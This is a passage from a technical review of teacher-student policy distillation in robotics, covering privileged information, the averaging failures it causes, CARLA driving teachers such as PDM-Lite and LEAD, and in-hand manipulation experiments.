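Song and colleagues tested this problem directly in work presented at NeurIPS 2025. They used three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker running, a dog walking and a humanoid walking. The teacher had the exact state, while the student had only the last three camera images and learned by behaviour cloning or DAgger with a squared-error loss. For comparison, they trained a policy directly on the images with the teacher's reinforcement learning algorithm.

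Their theory starts from the belief state, the probability of each possible state given everything the robot has observed and done. The decodability error at step h is

ε_h = E[1 − max_s b_h(s)],

where b_h(s) is the probability of state s. If the history leaves a 90% chance of one state and a 10% chance of another, the error for that history is 0.1. It is zero when the history determines the state.

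Song and colleagues prove that, for a student that applies the teacher's policy to its own estimate of the belief, with total reward between 0 and 1,

J(teacher) − J(student) ≤ 2 Σ ε_h + Σ E‖b_h − b̃_h‖₁.

Here b̃_h is the student's estimate, and the last term sums how far its probabilities are from the true belief. If the decodability error is 0.001 at each of 100 steps, the first term alone allows a loss of 0.2, a fifth of the maximum reward.

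The second term reflects the student's short memory. A closely related quantity, the belief contraction error, measures the difference between the belief based on the full history and the belief based on only the last few observations and actions. Reinforcement learning requires this error to be small, since otherwise a few images are a poor substitute for the whole history. Distillation also requires a small decodability error, because the student is trained to reproduce decisions that depend on the exact state.

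An example adapted from Song and colleagues' slides shows why this extra requirement matters. The hidden state is 0 or 1, and the robot earns a reward for choosing the matching action. Each image shows the right number 90% of the time. If the state never changes, the student can combine images, and the chance that its best guess is wrong falls from 10% after one image to 2.8% after three and 0.9% after five. Copying the teacher then works well after the first few steps.

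If the state is drawn afresh at every step, earlier images are useless and the error stays at 10%. Reinforcement learning finds the best available rule, which is to follow the current image, and is right 90% of the time. The imitator reproduces the teacher's average behaviour, so it follows the image 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, which makes it right only 82% of the time. If one wrong action ends the run, the gap grows with the length of the task. With images that are right 99% of the time, the reinforcement learning policy completes 74% of 30-step runs and the imitator 55%.

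An imitator that always took its most probable action would avoid the loss in this example, but a student trained with squared error on continuous motor commands can only output the average.

Song and colleagues generalise the example to tasks where each observation identifies the state with probability 1 − δ and may be misleading otherwise. If the state changes predictably, the distilled student's loss is at most a constant times δ, plus 2H√S(8δ)^(L/2), where H is the number of steps, S is the number of states and L is the number of observations the student remembers. When δ is below 1/8, each additional observation the student remembers shrinks the second term. If the state changes randomly, then in some tasks the student's behaviour must differ from the teacher's by an amount that grows with δH, however long the student's memory.

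### Motor noise in the experiments

The experimental results were broadly consistent with this. Without random disturbances, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and trained faster than reinforcement learning. Behaviour cloning was competitive for the walker but fell behind for the dog and humanoid. It also lost more performance as Song and colleagues lengthened the runs from 50 to 450 steps. Foster, Block and Misra had found little such effect in similar tasks where missing information did not limit imitation. Song and colleagues therefore suggest that missing information, more than a shortage of data, causes errors to build up.

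They then made the motors unreliable by adding random noise to every action, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and gave the students two, three or four images. The advantage of reinforcement learning over DAgger generally grew with the noise. More images did not help distillation. They sometimes improved reinforcement learning, but training took longer.

This does not contradict Lee and colleagues, whose blind robot failed to learn by direct reinforcement learning. The tasks and algorithms were different, and Song and colleagues trained their reinforcement learning policies for 50,000 episodes. Song and colleagues' result is about which method performs better in the end when both can learn the task.

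Other measurements fit the theory less well. Song and colleagues estimated the belief contraction error by comparing networks given two to five images with one given ten. The error fell only slightly as images were added. It was largest on the dog task, even though reinforcement learning came closer to the best performance on that task than on the other two.

They also trained networks to predict the exact state from up to five images. The networks predicted joint angles well but rotation speeds poorly. The squared error was 0.006 for the angle of the humanoid's left elbow and 0.82 for the rotation speed of its left ankle, on a scale where always guessing the average scores about 1. Errors were larger at the start of a run, when the student had seen little. The 2026 revision of the paper notes that weak networks or limited data could account for some of the error, so the test does not prove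 that the full history leaves the state uncertain.

### Why a noisier teacher can be better to copy

Uncertainty about the state does no harm if the teacher would take the same action in every possible state. Song and colleagues therefore replace the decodability error with an action-prediction error, E[1 − max_a q̄_h(a)], where q̄_h(a) is the average probability of the teacher taking action a, given the belief. If two states are equally likely but the teacher does the same thing in both, the decodability error is 0.5 and the action-prediction error is zero. For a teacher that always takes the same action in a given state, the action-prediction error is never larger than the decodability error, and it gives a tighter bound.

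This suggests choosing a teacher whose actions vary less between similar states. To get one, Song and colleagues trained teachers under motor noise of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, then distilled each with DAgger in a simulator with noise of 0.2. The teacher trained at 0.2 was the best policy for that simulator, but some teachers trained with more noise had a lower action-prediction error, and their students earned more reward. The improvement was large for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

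Suppose a robot that is about to trip can step on a narrow ledge to the left or on wide ground to the right. The ledge is slightly better in one state and the wide ground is better in another, but the student cannot tell the two states apart. A teacher with exact motors picks the better foothold in each state, so a student trained with squared error aims between the two footholds. With unreliable motors, the ledge is too risky in either state, so the teacher always chooses the wide ground and the student can copy it.

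Too much noise could make the teacher's choices diverge again, because some states might have no safe action left. The 2026 revision also points out that motor noise is not guaranteed to make a teacher's actions more alike. When Song and colleagues removed the noise from the simulator used for distillation, the advantage disappeared, and the teacher trained without noise was the best one to copy.

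## What goes wrong when a driving teacher sees too much?

A driving teacher with too much information brakes, waits and pulls out for reasons that do not appear in the student's camera images. The student learns weak or badly timed versions of those actions. Researchers have tested this in CARLA by changing how the teacher drives and retraining the same student. The teacher's score barely changed and the student's rose, although it is less certain how much of the rise came from the teacher's new driving.

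### How CARLA scores a drive

*CARLA* (2017) introduced a free simulator for urban driving with configurable sensors. A public contest, the CARLA Leaderboard, ranks drivers by driving score. The score for one route is the percentage completed multiplied by an infraction factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every offence. In version 2.0, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the factor by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that covers 80% of a route, hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 80 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 33.6. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the overall score is the average over all routes.

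This formula penalizes long routes heavily. Zimmerlin's master's thesis, *Tackling CARLA Leaderboard 2.0 with End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2024), gives the example of a route with 93 traffic scenarios. A car that collides in 20% of them hits about 19 vehicles and scores 100 × 0.6¹⁹, or 0.006.

The formula can also reward stopping early. If a car hits one vehicle per kilometre, it scores 0.6 points for finishing a 10 km route but 20 × 0.36 = 7.2 for stopping after 2 km. Zimmerlin's own contest entry stopped on purpose after 1.5 km. CARLA's organisers later made the penalty linear to remove this incentive. A higher score under the older formula may therefore reflect an earlier stop rather than safer driving.

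### The 2019 starting point

The teacher in *Learning by Cheating* learned from four hours of driving by CARLA's autopilot, and its input includes a map that covers a 64-metre square. In every situation, it outputs a path for each of four commands: follow the lane, turn left, turn right and go straight. The student can therefore learn to turn right at a junction where the recorded car turned left.

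The researchers measured how much each part of the method contributed, using routes in a town and weather the student had not trained on.

| How the student trained | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| Copying the autopilot directly | 20% |
| Copying the teacher on recorded drives | 16% |
| Copying the teacher, including on the student's own drives | 64% |
| Copying the teacher on recorded drives, for all four commands | 96% |
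| Copying the teacher on its own drives too, for all four commands | 100% |

Putting a privileged teacher between the autopilot and the student did not improve results by itself. The improvement came from using the teacher to generate labels that no recording contained. The researchers also trained one network to reconstruct the map from the camera image and another to drive from the reconstruction. The better version of this two-network approach completed 62% of routes in the same conditions.

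The student completed every test-town route in new weather on the original CARLA benchmark, which does not count collisions or red-light violations as failures. On the stricter NoCrash benchmark, where a serious collision ends the run, the student completed 85% of routes in dense traffic in the new town and weather, compared with the previous best of 67%.

A newer version of CARLA changed the graphics and the pedestrians' behaviour, and made dense traffic much harder. In the new town with familiar weather, the student completed 51% of routes, its teacher 46% and the autopilot 60%. Since the student was already about as good as its teacher, the obvious next step was to use a more skilful teacher. In unfamiliar weather with no traffic, the teacher completed every route and the student only 70%. Weather changes the camera image but not the map, so the student failed because of its vision, not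 the teacher's demonstrations.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, better teachers produced better students in the years that followed, so engineers designed teachers mainly for performance. By 2025, however, students' performance had levelled off well below that of their teachers.

### PDM-Lite and the flickering brake

The teacher in both of the main experiments is PDM-Lite, a hand-written program that can handle all 38 scenario types in Leaderboard 2.0. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) describes it as a popular choice for imitation learning. It works in five steps:

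1. It uses the simulator's map to plot a detailed path along the route.
2. It finds vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs on that path, and calculates a safe approach speed for each with a standard car-following formula. It adopts the lowest.
3. It forecasts how other road users will move over the next two seconds, assuming that drivers keep their current steering, throttle and brake settings.
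4. If its own predicted movement overlaps with theirs, it sets its target speed to zero.
5. It converts the path and target speed into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The student, TransFuser++, receives a camera image, a laser scan, its own speed and the next point on the route. It predicts a path and a target speed from the current inputs alone.

Zimmerlin found that an error in PDM-Lite's program hardly affected the teacher but badly impaired what the student learned. When the teacher predicted a collision, it set the target speed to zero. In the next frame, it forecast its own movement as if it were already stopping, found no collision and restored the original speed. The target speed therefore alternated between zero and, for example, 8 metres per second. Braking in every second frame was enough to stop the teacher's car, but the student could not tell the two kinds of frame apart,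 so it learned a speed in between. This is policy averaging, and the hidden information is a detail of the teacher's own program. Correcting the error did not change the teacher's scores, but Zimmerlin describes the correction as critical for the student.

### Braking for a pedestrian behind a parked car

Students still braked too weakly after the flicker was gone. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024) traced this to the teacher's driving style. The teacher, PDM-Lite, slowed down as soon as it calculated that a pedestrian would step into its path, even if a parked vehicle still blocked the camera's view.

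This could harm the student in two ways. Before the pedestrian appears, the slowing is unsupported behaviour, as with the child behind the parked van. By the time the pedestrian appears, the teacher's car is already slow, so the recordings contain few examples of a pedestrian directly ahead of a fast-moving car, the situation in which the student most needs to brake.

Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the teacher's settings so that it braked later and harder, when a pedestrian was easier to see, and stopped about four metres away. For pedestrians, traffic lights and stop signs, they cut the time gap in the car-following formula from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds. They report that students trained on the new recordings hit roughly a quarter as many pedestrians, while the teacher hit them at the same rate as before.

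The paper mentions the fourfold figure in its text but gives no breakdown. Zimmerlin's thesis documents the same change in more detail and reports a much smaller improvement. Across 400 short routes and three training runs, pedestrian collisions fell 35%, from 0.31 to 0.20 per kilometre. The average driving score rose from 78.9 to 84.8, more than the two or three points by which repeated runs usually differ.

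Even that figure may not be due entirely to the braking style, because the teacher's normal cruising speed fell from 80% to 72% of the speed limit in the same round of changes. Zimmerlin expects the lower speed to have had a minor effect, but braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling 10% slower needs about 19% less distance to stop.

The thesis's results for other infractions suggest that hidden pedestrians were only part of the problem. Collisions with fixed objects fell by 69%, and stop-sign violations fell from 0.21 to 0.04 per kilometre. Parked vans do not usually hide objects such as guardrails. For visible objects, the likelier explanation is that a sharp stop close to the object is easier to learn than a long, gradual approach. Red-light violations, however, rose from 0.06 to 0.13 per kilometre.

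### Why the student still fails at night

The later-braking teacher still had the pedestrian's exact position, and its new settings did not depend on how visible the pedestrian was. By the time it braked, the pedestrian had usually come into view in daylight, but often had not in the dark.

In an example from Zimmerlin and colleagues, the student turns at a junction at night with a pedestrian in the road. The pedestrian is barely visible until the headlights reach them a couple of frames before the collision, and the student does not brake in time. The teacher would have braked earlier, while the camera image was still dark.

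Zimmerlin and colleagues think the student had left its training distribution, the range of situations the recordings cover. In the teacher's recordings, the car is already slowing when its headlights light up a pedestrian. The student reaches the same place at full turning speed. By then it has the information it needs, but it has not learned to brake in that situation.

DAgger could add the missing examples, but Zimmerlin used only behaviour cloning to keep training simple. Better recovery would not make the pedestrian visible sooner, though. If the headlights reach the pedestrian too late for the car to stop, the only safe policy is to approach more slowly in the dark, which PDM-Lite never needed to demonstrate.

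### Limiting the teacher to what the student can see

Nguyen and colleagues redesigned PDM-Lite to account for the student's limits and called the new teacher LEAD. They name two mismatches between teacher and student. In *visibility asymmetry*, the teacher acts on parts of the scene that the student's sensors do not cover. In *uncertainty asymmetry*, the teacher acts on exact values that the student has to estimate.

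The second can matter even when nothing is hidden. Suppose an oncoming car is 60 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second, and a left turn across its path takes five seconds. The teacher calculates that the car will arrive in six seconds, so it turns. If the student's estimate of the speed can be wrong by 25%, the student cannot tell whether the gap is safe, because the car might arrive in 4.8 seconds, before the turn is finished.

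To reduce visibility asymmetry, the new teacher

- ignores road users outside the camera's view, and takes account of weather and time of day in deciding which ones are visible;
- responds only to traffic lights within the camera's view;
- drives no faster than nearby traffic, even where the speed limit is higher, because the student is not told the limit.

To reduce uncertainty asymmetry, it

- brakes for visible hazards nearby, even if it has not predicted a collision;
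- slows down at night and in heavy rain;
- treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

The lead author's master's thesis, *Addressing the Fundamental Barriers towards End-to-End Driving in Simulation* (Nguyen, 2025), gives more detail. The new teacher stops for a pedestrian once the pedestrian is moving and enough of their pixels are visible. PDM-Lite avoided emergency vehicles by slowing very slightly at just the right moment. The new teacher makes a full stop and waits until the danger has passed, which is much easier to copy.

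The teacher also slows down at junctions where something blocks the view and in narrow streets lined with parked cars. Hiding information from the teacher is not enough, because a teacher that ignored hidden cars would drive past a blind corner at full speed, and so would its student. As in Poisoned Doors, a student that only imitates cannot learn a cautious action that its teacher never takes, so Nguyen had to write that caution into the teacher's rules.

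The restrictions also mean that the teacher can make mistakes. In one example from the thesis, the teacher starts to pass a construction site because an oncoming car is outside its permitted field of view. It then has to stop halfway when the car comes into view.

Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student network on recordings from each teacher. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about two kilometres, and Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each built around one scenario. The table gives driving scores, and the students' scores are averages over three training runs.

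| Teacher | Teacher on Longest6 v2 | Student on Longest6 v2 | Teacher on Bench2Drive | Student on Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | 73 | 22.51 ± 4.42 | 97.0 | 83.56 ± 0.32 |
| LEAD | 73 | 34.05 ± 1.50 | 96.8 | 84.94 ± 0.50 |

The student's score rose by half on the long routes and by just over one point on the short ones. The teacher's driving score stayed almost the same, but its average route completion on Longest6 v2 fell from 100% to 93%, and its share of routes without any infraction on Bench2Drive rose from 92.3% to 96.6%.

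### How much of the gain came from the teacher?

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the improvement to aligning the teacher with the student, and say that the two datasets match in size and in the places they cover. Nguyen's thesis gives the same final scores, 34.05 and 84.94, but attributes them to changes in both the teacher and the dataset. The dataset changes include 30 additional weather settings, larger simulated positioning errors and a new scenario in which the car stops at a red light with no vehicle in front. Any of these could help a student even if the teacher stayed the same.

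The thesis also gives a different starting score on Longest6 v2, 28.88 ± 10.20 instead of the paper's 22.51 ± 4.42. If the ranges are standard deviations over three runs, the paper's improvement of 11.5 points is about four times its standard error (the uncertainty in the difference between the averages). The thesis's improvement of 5.2 points is smaller than its standard error of about 6, so chance could explain it.

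Route completion in the thesis fell from 75% to 63%, and driving less can raise the score, as the stop-early example showed. But the shorter distance explains only part of the change. Vehicle collisions fell from 155 to 95, which is about 27% fewer for the same distance. Red-light violations fell from 65 to 8, possibly helped by the new red-light scenario.

On Bench2Drive, collisions with vehicles fell from 183 to 134 and with pedestrians from 21 to 12, but collisions with fixed objects rose from 15 to 46 and lane departures from 18 to 45. Nguyen attributes some of the lane departures to the student's attempts to drive around obstacles, a manoeuvre it copied from the new teacher.

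### Skilled teachers and useful teachers

Despite these doubts, both experiments support the conclusion that a teacher's own score is a poor guide to how well its student will drive. Correcting the flickering brake is perhaps the clearest case, because it left the teacher's scores unchanged and the flicker was clearly not a better way to drive. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider separately how well an expert drives, how easily a student can learn from it, and whether the student can be deployed. They note that a slightly conservative teacher with realistic sensors may be more useful than a perfect one.

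The teacher's driving skill still matters. Zimmerlin and colleagues' student completed 67% of Bench2Drive routes without an infraction, compared with 33% for the best earlier student. The earlier students had learned from a different teacher, Think2Drive, and Zimmerlin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to their own teacher, PDM-Lite, driving better. The student networks also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the teacher's contribution.

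The experiments also do not show that excess information explains most of the gap between teacher and student. After the change of teacher, the student still scored 34 on Longest6 v2, compared with the teacher's 73. Better route information, more data, more sensors and a larger network later raised the student's score to 62. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to the usual weaknesses of behaviour cloning.

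The improved student also drives worse on unfamiliar streets. In a town excluded from its training data, it scored 4.04 on a version of the driving score adjusted for distance, while PDM-Lite scored 58.5. When the training data included that town, the student scored 14.65.

All these results come from one simulator and hand-written teachers, with three training runs per condition. Nguyen and colleagues adjusted the teacher's driving rules by hand, and they leave open whether this would work with human drivers or with teachers that are themselves trained.

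### Newer evidence from 2026

*Pictura* (2026) provides evidence about trained teachers by comparing a policy trained on privileged information with Alberti, a policy trained only on camera views. The researchers measured how strongly another road user affected each policy's estimate of future reward and its probability of braking. Alberti's response shrank as the road user became harder to see and reached zero when the road user was fully hidden, but the privileged policy continued to respond.

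They then let both policies take over a car approaching a blind corner. The privileged policy accelerated if no vehicle was hidden there. Alberti was equally cautious whether or not a vehicle was hidden, which is sensible because it could not tell the difference. A trained teacher can therefore have the same problem as PDM-Lite. The researchers expect a student distilled from the privileged policy to inherit this behaviour, but the experiment did not show this.

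*OPTED* (2026) shows that distillation can still be worthwhile when the teacher has information that the student's cameras lack. The paper trains a privileged teacher by reinforcement learning in a simplified simulator that produces no camera images. The teacher then corrects camera-driven students on their own drives in AlpaSim, a simulator that does produce images. Driving scores improved for two different student networks, and by more than with the alternative methods tested. The paper suggests LEAD's approach as a way to address the remaining mismatch in future work.

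## What do robot hands and arms lose in distillation?

Students that control robot hands and arms mainly lose information about contact and about objects that the robot itself hides. A hand covers the object it is holding, and an arm blocks the camera's view of the objects it is pushing, whereas a driving student misses hazards hidden by other things, such as parked vans. In simulation, students that still receive the object's position often perform within a few percentage points of their teachers. Some students fail most of the time on real robots, although inaccurate simulation can cause much of that drop in performance.

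### What the teacher has and the camera lacks

A simulator can give a manipulation teacher the object's pose (its position and orientation), velocity, mass and friction, as well as the contact forces. A camera can show the pose while the object is in view, but it cannot measure force, and mass and friction affect the image only through how the object moves. Once the fingers close, they hide part of the object and the contact points where slipping begins. Joint sensors still measure where the fingers are, but an object can slip without changing how the fingers move.

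Abuelsamen finds that 54 of the 113 methods surveyed train by reinforcement learning in simulation, mostly with such privileged information, and that about half of those add distillation. Success rates are hard to compare across the 113 papers because the 98 that state a criterion for success all use different ones, and only 70 report how many trials a rate is based on.

Comparisons within a paper are more useful than comparisons between papers. If teacher and student run in the same simulator, the difference in their performance comes from missing information or imperfect training. If the same student does worse on the robot than in the simulator, the simulator is probably inaccurate in some way. Few papers report enough results to make both comparisons.

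### Turning an object in the hand

In-hand reorientation means turning a held object to a chosen orientation without putting it down. Chen, Xu and Agrawal gave their teacher the object's pose and velocity, but not its shape, its friction or where the fingers touched it. Their first student received the same inputs as the teacher except the velocities.

| Test in simulation, hand facing up | Teacher | Student |
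|---|---|---|
| Varied geometric shapes | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Household objects | 80.4% | 81.0% |
| Geometric shapes, random physics and noise | 88.0% | 80.3% |
| Household objects, random physics and noise | 72.3% | 65.9% |
| Trained on geometric shapes, tested on household objects | 68.8% | 59.6% |

A student with memory can recover velocity by comparing observations over time, which probably explains why this student lost so little in the first two tests. Noise makes that comparison less reliable, and when noise was added, the gap between student and teacher grew to six or eight points.

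Students that used cameras had a harder task. Chen, Xu and Agrawal trained a separate student for each of six objects, and success ranged from 50% for a toy brick to 90% for a mug. A symmetric brick looks the same in several orientations. The teacher knows the true orientation and may turn the brick differently in each case, so the student gets conflicting labels for the same image. To reduce this problem, the researchers also counted an attempt as successful when the brick's visible shape matched the target. This makes the student's test easier than the teacher's, so the scores do not directly measure how much performance the student lost.

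The teacher had also learned to throw the object into the air with a spin and catch it at the right moment. Chen, Xu and Agrawal tested only in simulation. They checked that the forces were realistic and that the policy could handle heavier objects, but they could not rule out that it was exploiting the simulator. If it was, a student that copied the throw would fail on a real hand.

Chen, Tippur and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Dexterity*, moved the task to a real hand that reaches down from above and uses a single depth camera. They trained the student to imitate the teacher's actions rather than estimate the object's pose, because differently shaped objects have no common definition of orientation. The student first trained with complete three-dimensional views of the object, including parts the fingers would hide, and then with realistic partial views. Its performance dropped at the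 switch but recovered. In 7,500 simulated tests, the final student performed nearly as well as the teacher despite seeing only part of the object.

The larger loss came in moving from simulation to the real robot. With a tolerance of 0.4 radians (23 degrees), the student's success rate fell from 96% in simulation to 79% on the real hand for familiar shapes, and from 85% to 55% for new ones. With twice the tolerance, the difference almost disappeared. The rate was 98% in both settings for familiar shapes, and 87% in simulation and 86% on the real hand for new ones. On a table, the real hand could still turn the objects but was less precise. *Visual Dexterity* attributes part of this imprecision to the network that determines when to stop, which estimates the remaining rotation poorly once the object is close to its target.

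Without a table underneath, the hand dropped a duck-shaped object in 56% of real trials, compared with about 20% in simulation. The cause could be the simulator's approximate model of contact, or the real duck's surface may have made it harder to hold. The paper also suggests that the student may notice slipping too late, because it acts only 12 times a second and has to infer contact from a partly blocked view.

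### Finding an object in clutter

In a cluttered box, the student may also lack information about the objects around its target. In *RetrDex*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an arm and hand to uncover a target at the bottom of a box of more than 20 household objects. The teacher receives the exact poses of the target and fingertips, the positions of the five nearest objects, and a summary of how the objects cover one another. The summary comes from a separate network trained to predict how much of the target is visible. The student receives only the arm's joint angles and the target's position in the camera image, for the last 15 time steps. It learned by behaviour cloning from successful teacher runs.

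Bai and colleagues report that the student inherited the teacher's stirring and poking but not its explicit reasoning about occlusion. The student lacks that reasoning because it has no measurements of the surrounding objects. Stirring probably survives because it is useful in many arrangements, so averaging the teacher's actions still produces a stir. The best object to push first depends on the arrangement, so averaging obscures that choice.

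No experiment measures this loss in the student. The closest evidence shows how much the teacher relied on the summary of occlusion. Training the teacher without it lowered the success rate in simulated trials from 91% to 76% with familiar targets, and from 74% to 50% with large unfamiliar ones.

On the real robot, the student uncovered seven different objects in 54 of 70 trials. Bai and colleagues tested the teacher only in simulation and the student only on the robot, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from missing information, imperfect cloning or inaccurate simulation. Some trials failed because camera tracking lost the target, and others because the student stirred too much and displaced it. The teacher's reward encouraged it to move surrounding objects, so the student may have copied excessive stirring from the teacher. The student may equally have kept stirring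 because it could not tell that the clutter was already out of the way.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison. Its system, TRACE, pushes eleven objects around a flat surface until a gripper can reach one of them. The arm blocks a fixed camera's view while it pushes, and the hidden objects keep moving, so two arrangements can look identical to the student but need different pushes. Boyalakuntla and colleagues take this premise from earlier work and do not measure how often it happens, but they designed the student to cope with it.

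Before the first push, the camera has a clear view of the whole scene. TRACE copies the scene into a simulator, where a teacher given every object's pose solves the task once. During the real attempt, the student receives the next few steps of this predicted solution, the positions of the objects it can see, and the time since it last saw each of the others. It also has a memory of earlier steps. In the simulated tests, Boyalakuntla and colleagues shifted the objects slightly after making the prediction, so that following it without adjustment would often fail.

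| Policy | Success in 511 simulated scenes |
|---|---|
| Teacher with complete information | 96.7% |
| Predicted solution, replayed without looking | 43.4% |
| Student cloned from 26,373 labels on the teacher's runs | 66.7% |
| Student cloned from 111,555 labels on the teacher's runs | 78.8% |
| Student trained on 26,373 labels in situations it reached itself | 87.8% |
| Student after three rounds of DAgger, 111,555 labels | 90.7% |

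The first cloned student was 30 points behind the teacher. DAgger recovered 24 of those points without changing the student's inputs, so missing information, such as where hidden objects are, can explain at most the remaining six. Imperfect training probably accounts for some of those six. Memory also helped, since a student without it succeeded in only 85.8% of scenes.

On a real arm, the student succeeded in 36 of 40 trials and the teacher in 38. To give the teacher complete information, the robot had to pull its arm out of the way about 17 times per trial, so the teacher's trials averaged 193 seconds, compared with 67 for the student's. The student's success rate was almost the same as in simulation, which suggests that simulation errors had little effect on it here. Pushing objects of known shape across a flat surface is easier to simulate than holding them between fingers.

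### Holding tools without a sense of touch

DAgger worked for TRACE partly because most bad pushes leave the objects within reach. It did not work in *In-Hand Manipulation of Articulated Tools* (Atar, Huang and colleagues, 2025), where a robot hand has to hold a hinged tool while opening and closing it. The teacher receives the tool's position, the angle of its hinge, the speed of both, and the forces at the hand's joints. The student receives only the positions of the hand's joints and the command to open or close.

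Atar and colleagues report that, with DAgger, partly informed students often dropped the tool early and so never explored the rest of the task. DAgger labels only the situations a student reaches, so these runs taught the student little about using the tool. They give no figures for this failure. *Visual Dexterity* avoided the problem by training above a table, where the hand could pick up a dropped object and continue. Atar and colleagues instead cloned stable teacher runs and applied random forces and twists in training to teach the student to withstand disturbances.

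In simulation, the teacher succeeded every time with all five tools. The student had about ten trials per tool on the real hand. It succeeded every time with tongs, a laparoscopic instrument and a stapler, but only 20% of the time with a surgical clamp and 30% with pliers.

Two other policies help separate the causes. The first also had no touch or force inputs, but presumably learned from successful runs on the real hand. It reached 90% with the clamp and 70% with the pliers. The second added touch and motor-force readings to the distilled student and reached 100% with both tools.

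The first policy recovered 70 of the 80 points the student had lost on the clamp and 40 of the 70 it had lost on the pliers. Better sensing cannot explain this improvement, which suggests that inaccurate simulation caused most of the student's failures, for example because the simulator did not reproduce the friction and looseness of real joints. Recovering the last 10 points for the clamp and 30 for the pliers required touch and force sensing.

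This split is rough because it comes from few trials and the policies differed in more than their inputs. The success rates also understate the loss. The student opened the stapler by only 11 millimetres on average, compared with 23 for the teacher in simulation, yet every attempt counted as a success.

In *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction* (2026), Chen, Ruan and colleagues measured the effect of missing senses more directly. They distilled one teacher into four students with different sensors, then had each student try to pick up a cube 30 times with a real robot hand. The student with vision and touch succeeded 28 times, the one without vision 14 times, the one without touch 11 times, and the one with only joint readings 8 times. All four also followed a reference motion taken from a human video, which may be why even the last one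 sometimes succeeded.

The students shared a teacher and a simulator, so the large differences come from their sensors. Removing touch had a smaller effect in simulation, where success across a range of tasks fell from 58% to 45%. The two tests used different tasks, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, touch may matter more on a real robot because it lets the student correct for errors in the simulator. If so, better sensors would reduce the losses from inaccurate simulation as well as those from missing information, so the two can't be treated as separate losses and added together.

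### Moving the teacher onto the real robot

Adding touch to a student is difficult because simulators reproduce touch sensors poorly. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues (2026), in *PTLD*, avoid simulating them. Their method, Privileged Tactile Latent Distillation, uses the real robot to teach the student what touch readings mean:

1. In simulation, they train a policy that receives the object's pose as well as joint readings and encodes them as a latent vector.
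2. They run this policy on a real hand inside a cell with four cameras, which track the object and supply its pose. The hand's 368 touch sensors record at the same time.
3. They train a new encoder to predict the latent vector from touch and joint readings.
4. They refine the new encoder with DAgger on the real hand.

After training, the hand no longer needs the cameras. Only the encoder changes, as in Kumar and colleagues' walking robot, but here the student learns from real sensor readings.

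*PTLD* also measures in simulation how much the object's pose helps the student, so differences between simulator and robot do not affect the result. The task was to keep an object rotating in the hand. A teacher with full information scored 159, a student with only joint readings scored 139, and a student that also received the pose scored 153. The pose therefore recovered about 14 of the 20 points lost in distillation.

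On the real hand, touch replaced much of that information. Chen, Mukadam and colleagues tested how accurately the latent vector captured changes in the object's orientation. The average error was 0.95 radians (54 degrees) when the encoder used only joint readings and 0.26 radians (15 degrees) when it also used touch. When an object slips, the fingers may keep moving as usual, so the joint readings are ambiguous. But the forces on the fingertips change, so a student with touch can respond.

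The touch-based policy performed 182% better on the rotation task than policies that used joint readings. To check that touch was responsible, the researchers repeated the procedure with joint readings instead of touch, and the resulting policy did worse. A touch-based student trained from a teacher that had only joint readings also did worse, so the better-informed teacher contributed too. The evidence for in-hand reorientation is weaker. The number of target orientations reached before a drop rose from 2.1 to 3.3, but there were only ten trials, and their results varied by about two targets.

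The student outperformed its teacher at rotating a cube. The researchers think the cameras' estimate of the cube's pose drifted over time, which misled the teacher but not the student, which relied on touch instead of that estimate.

The method needs an instrumented cell and objects of known shape, and large errors in the cameras' estimates would limit what the student can learn. Touch readings must also carry some information about the object's pose, so a tactile encoder can help a hand follow an object it is already holding but cannot locate one it has not touched.

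## Can a teacher that never needs to look teach a student to look?

A robot hand that has dropped an object has to search for it. A privileged teacher is always given the object's position, so it never searches. Active perception means moving to gain information, such as by turning a camera or feeling around with a gripper. A student can't learn such a movement from its teacher's labels if the teacher never makes it. But some students do learn to search by imitation, because a student that isn't given the object's position can try the teacher's ordinary actions as guesses.

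### Why labels alone are not enough

*Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls a teacher "impossibly good" if its extra information lets it get more reward than any policy without that information could. No learning algorithm can reproduce such a teacher, so the realistic goal is the best policy that the student's own inputs allow. The paper sets out conditions a teacher must meet for a student to find that policy from the teacher's advice alone.

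*TGRL* (2023) uses a test problem called Tiger Door, which shows why some teachers cannot help. In a simplified version, one of two doors hides a treasure with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger with a reward of -10. Pressing a button reveals which is which but reduces the total reward by 1. The teacher is given the treasure's location, so it opens the right door immediately and earns 10. The best policy without that information presses the button first and earns 9. An imitator averages the teacher's policy over the two possible locations, as in Poisoned Doors, so it opens a door at random and earns 0 on average.

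Giving some training examples more weight than others does not solve this. Let q(press|s) be the teacher's probability of pressing the button in state s, and let w(s) be the weight on examples from that state. The best imitator's probability of pressing is then

π(press|o) = Σ w(s) p(s|o) q(press|s) / Σ w(s) p(s|o).

The teacher never presses the button, so q(press|s) is zero in both states and the weighted average is zero for any choice of weights. Neither more data nor DAgger changes this. The teacher's labels would be useful after a press, when the student's history shows where the treasure is, but they don't teach the student to press.

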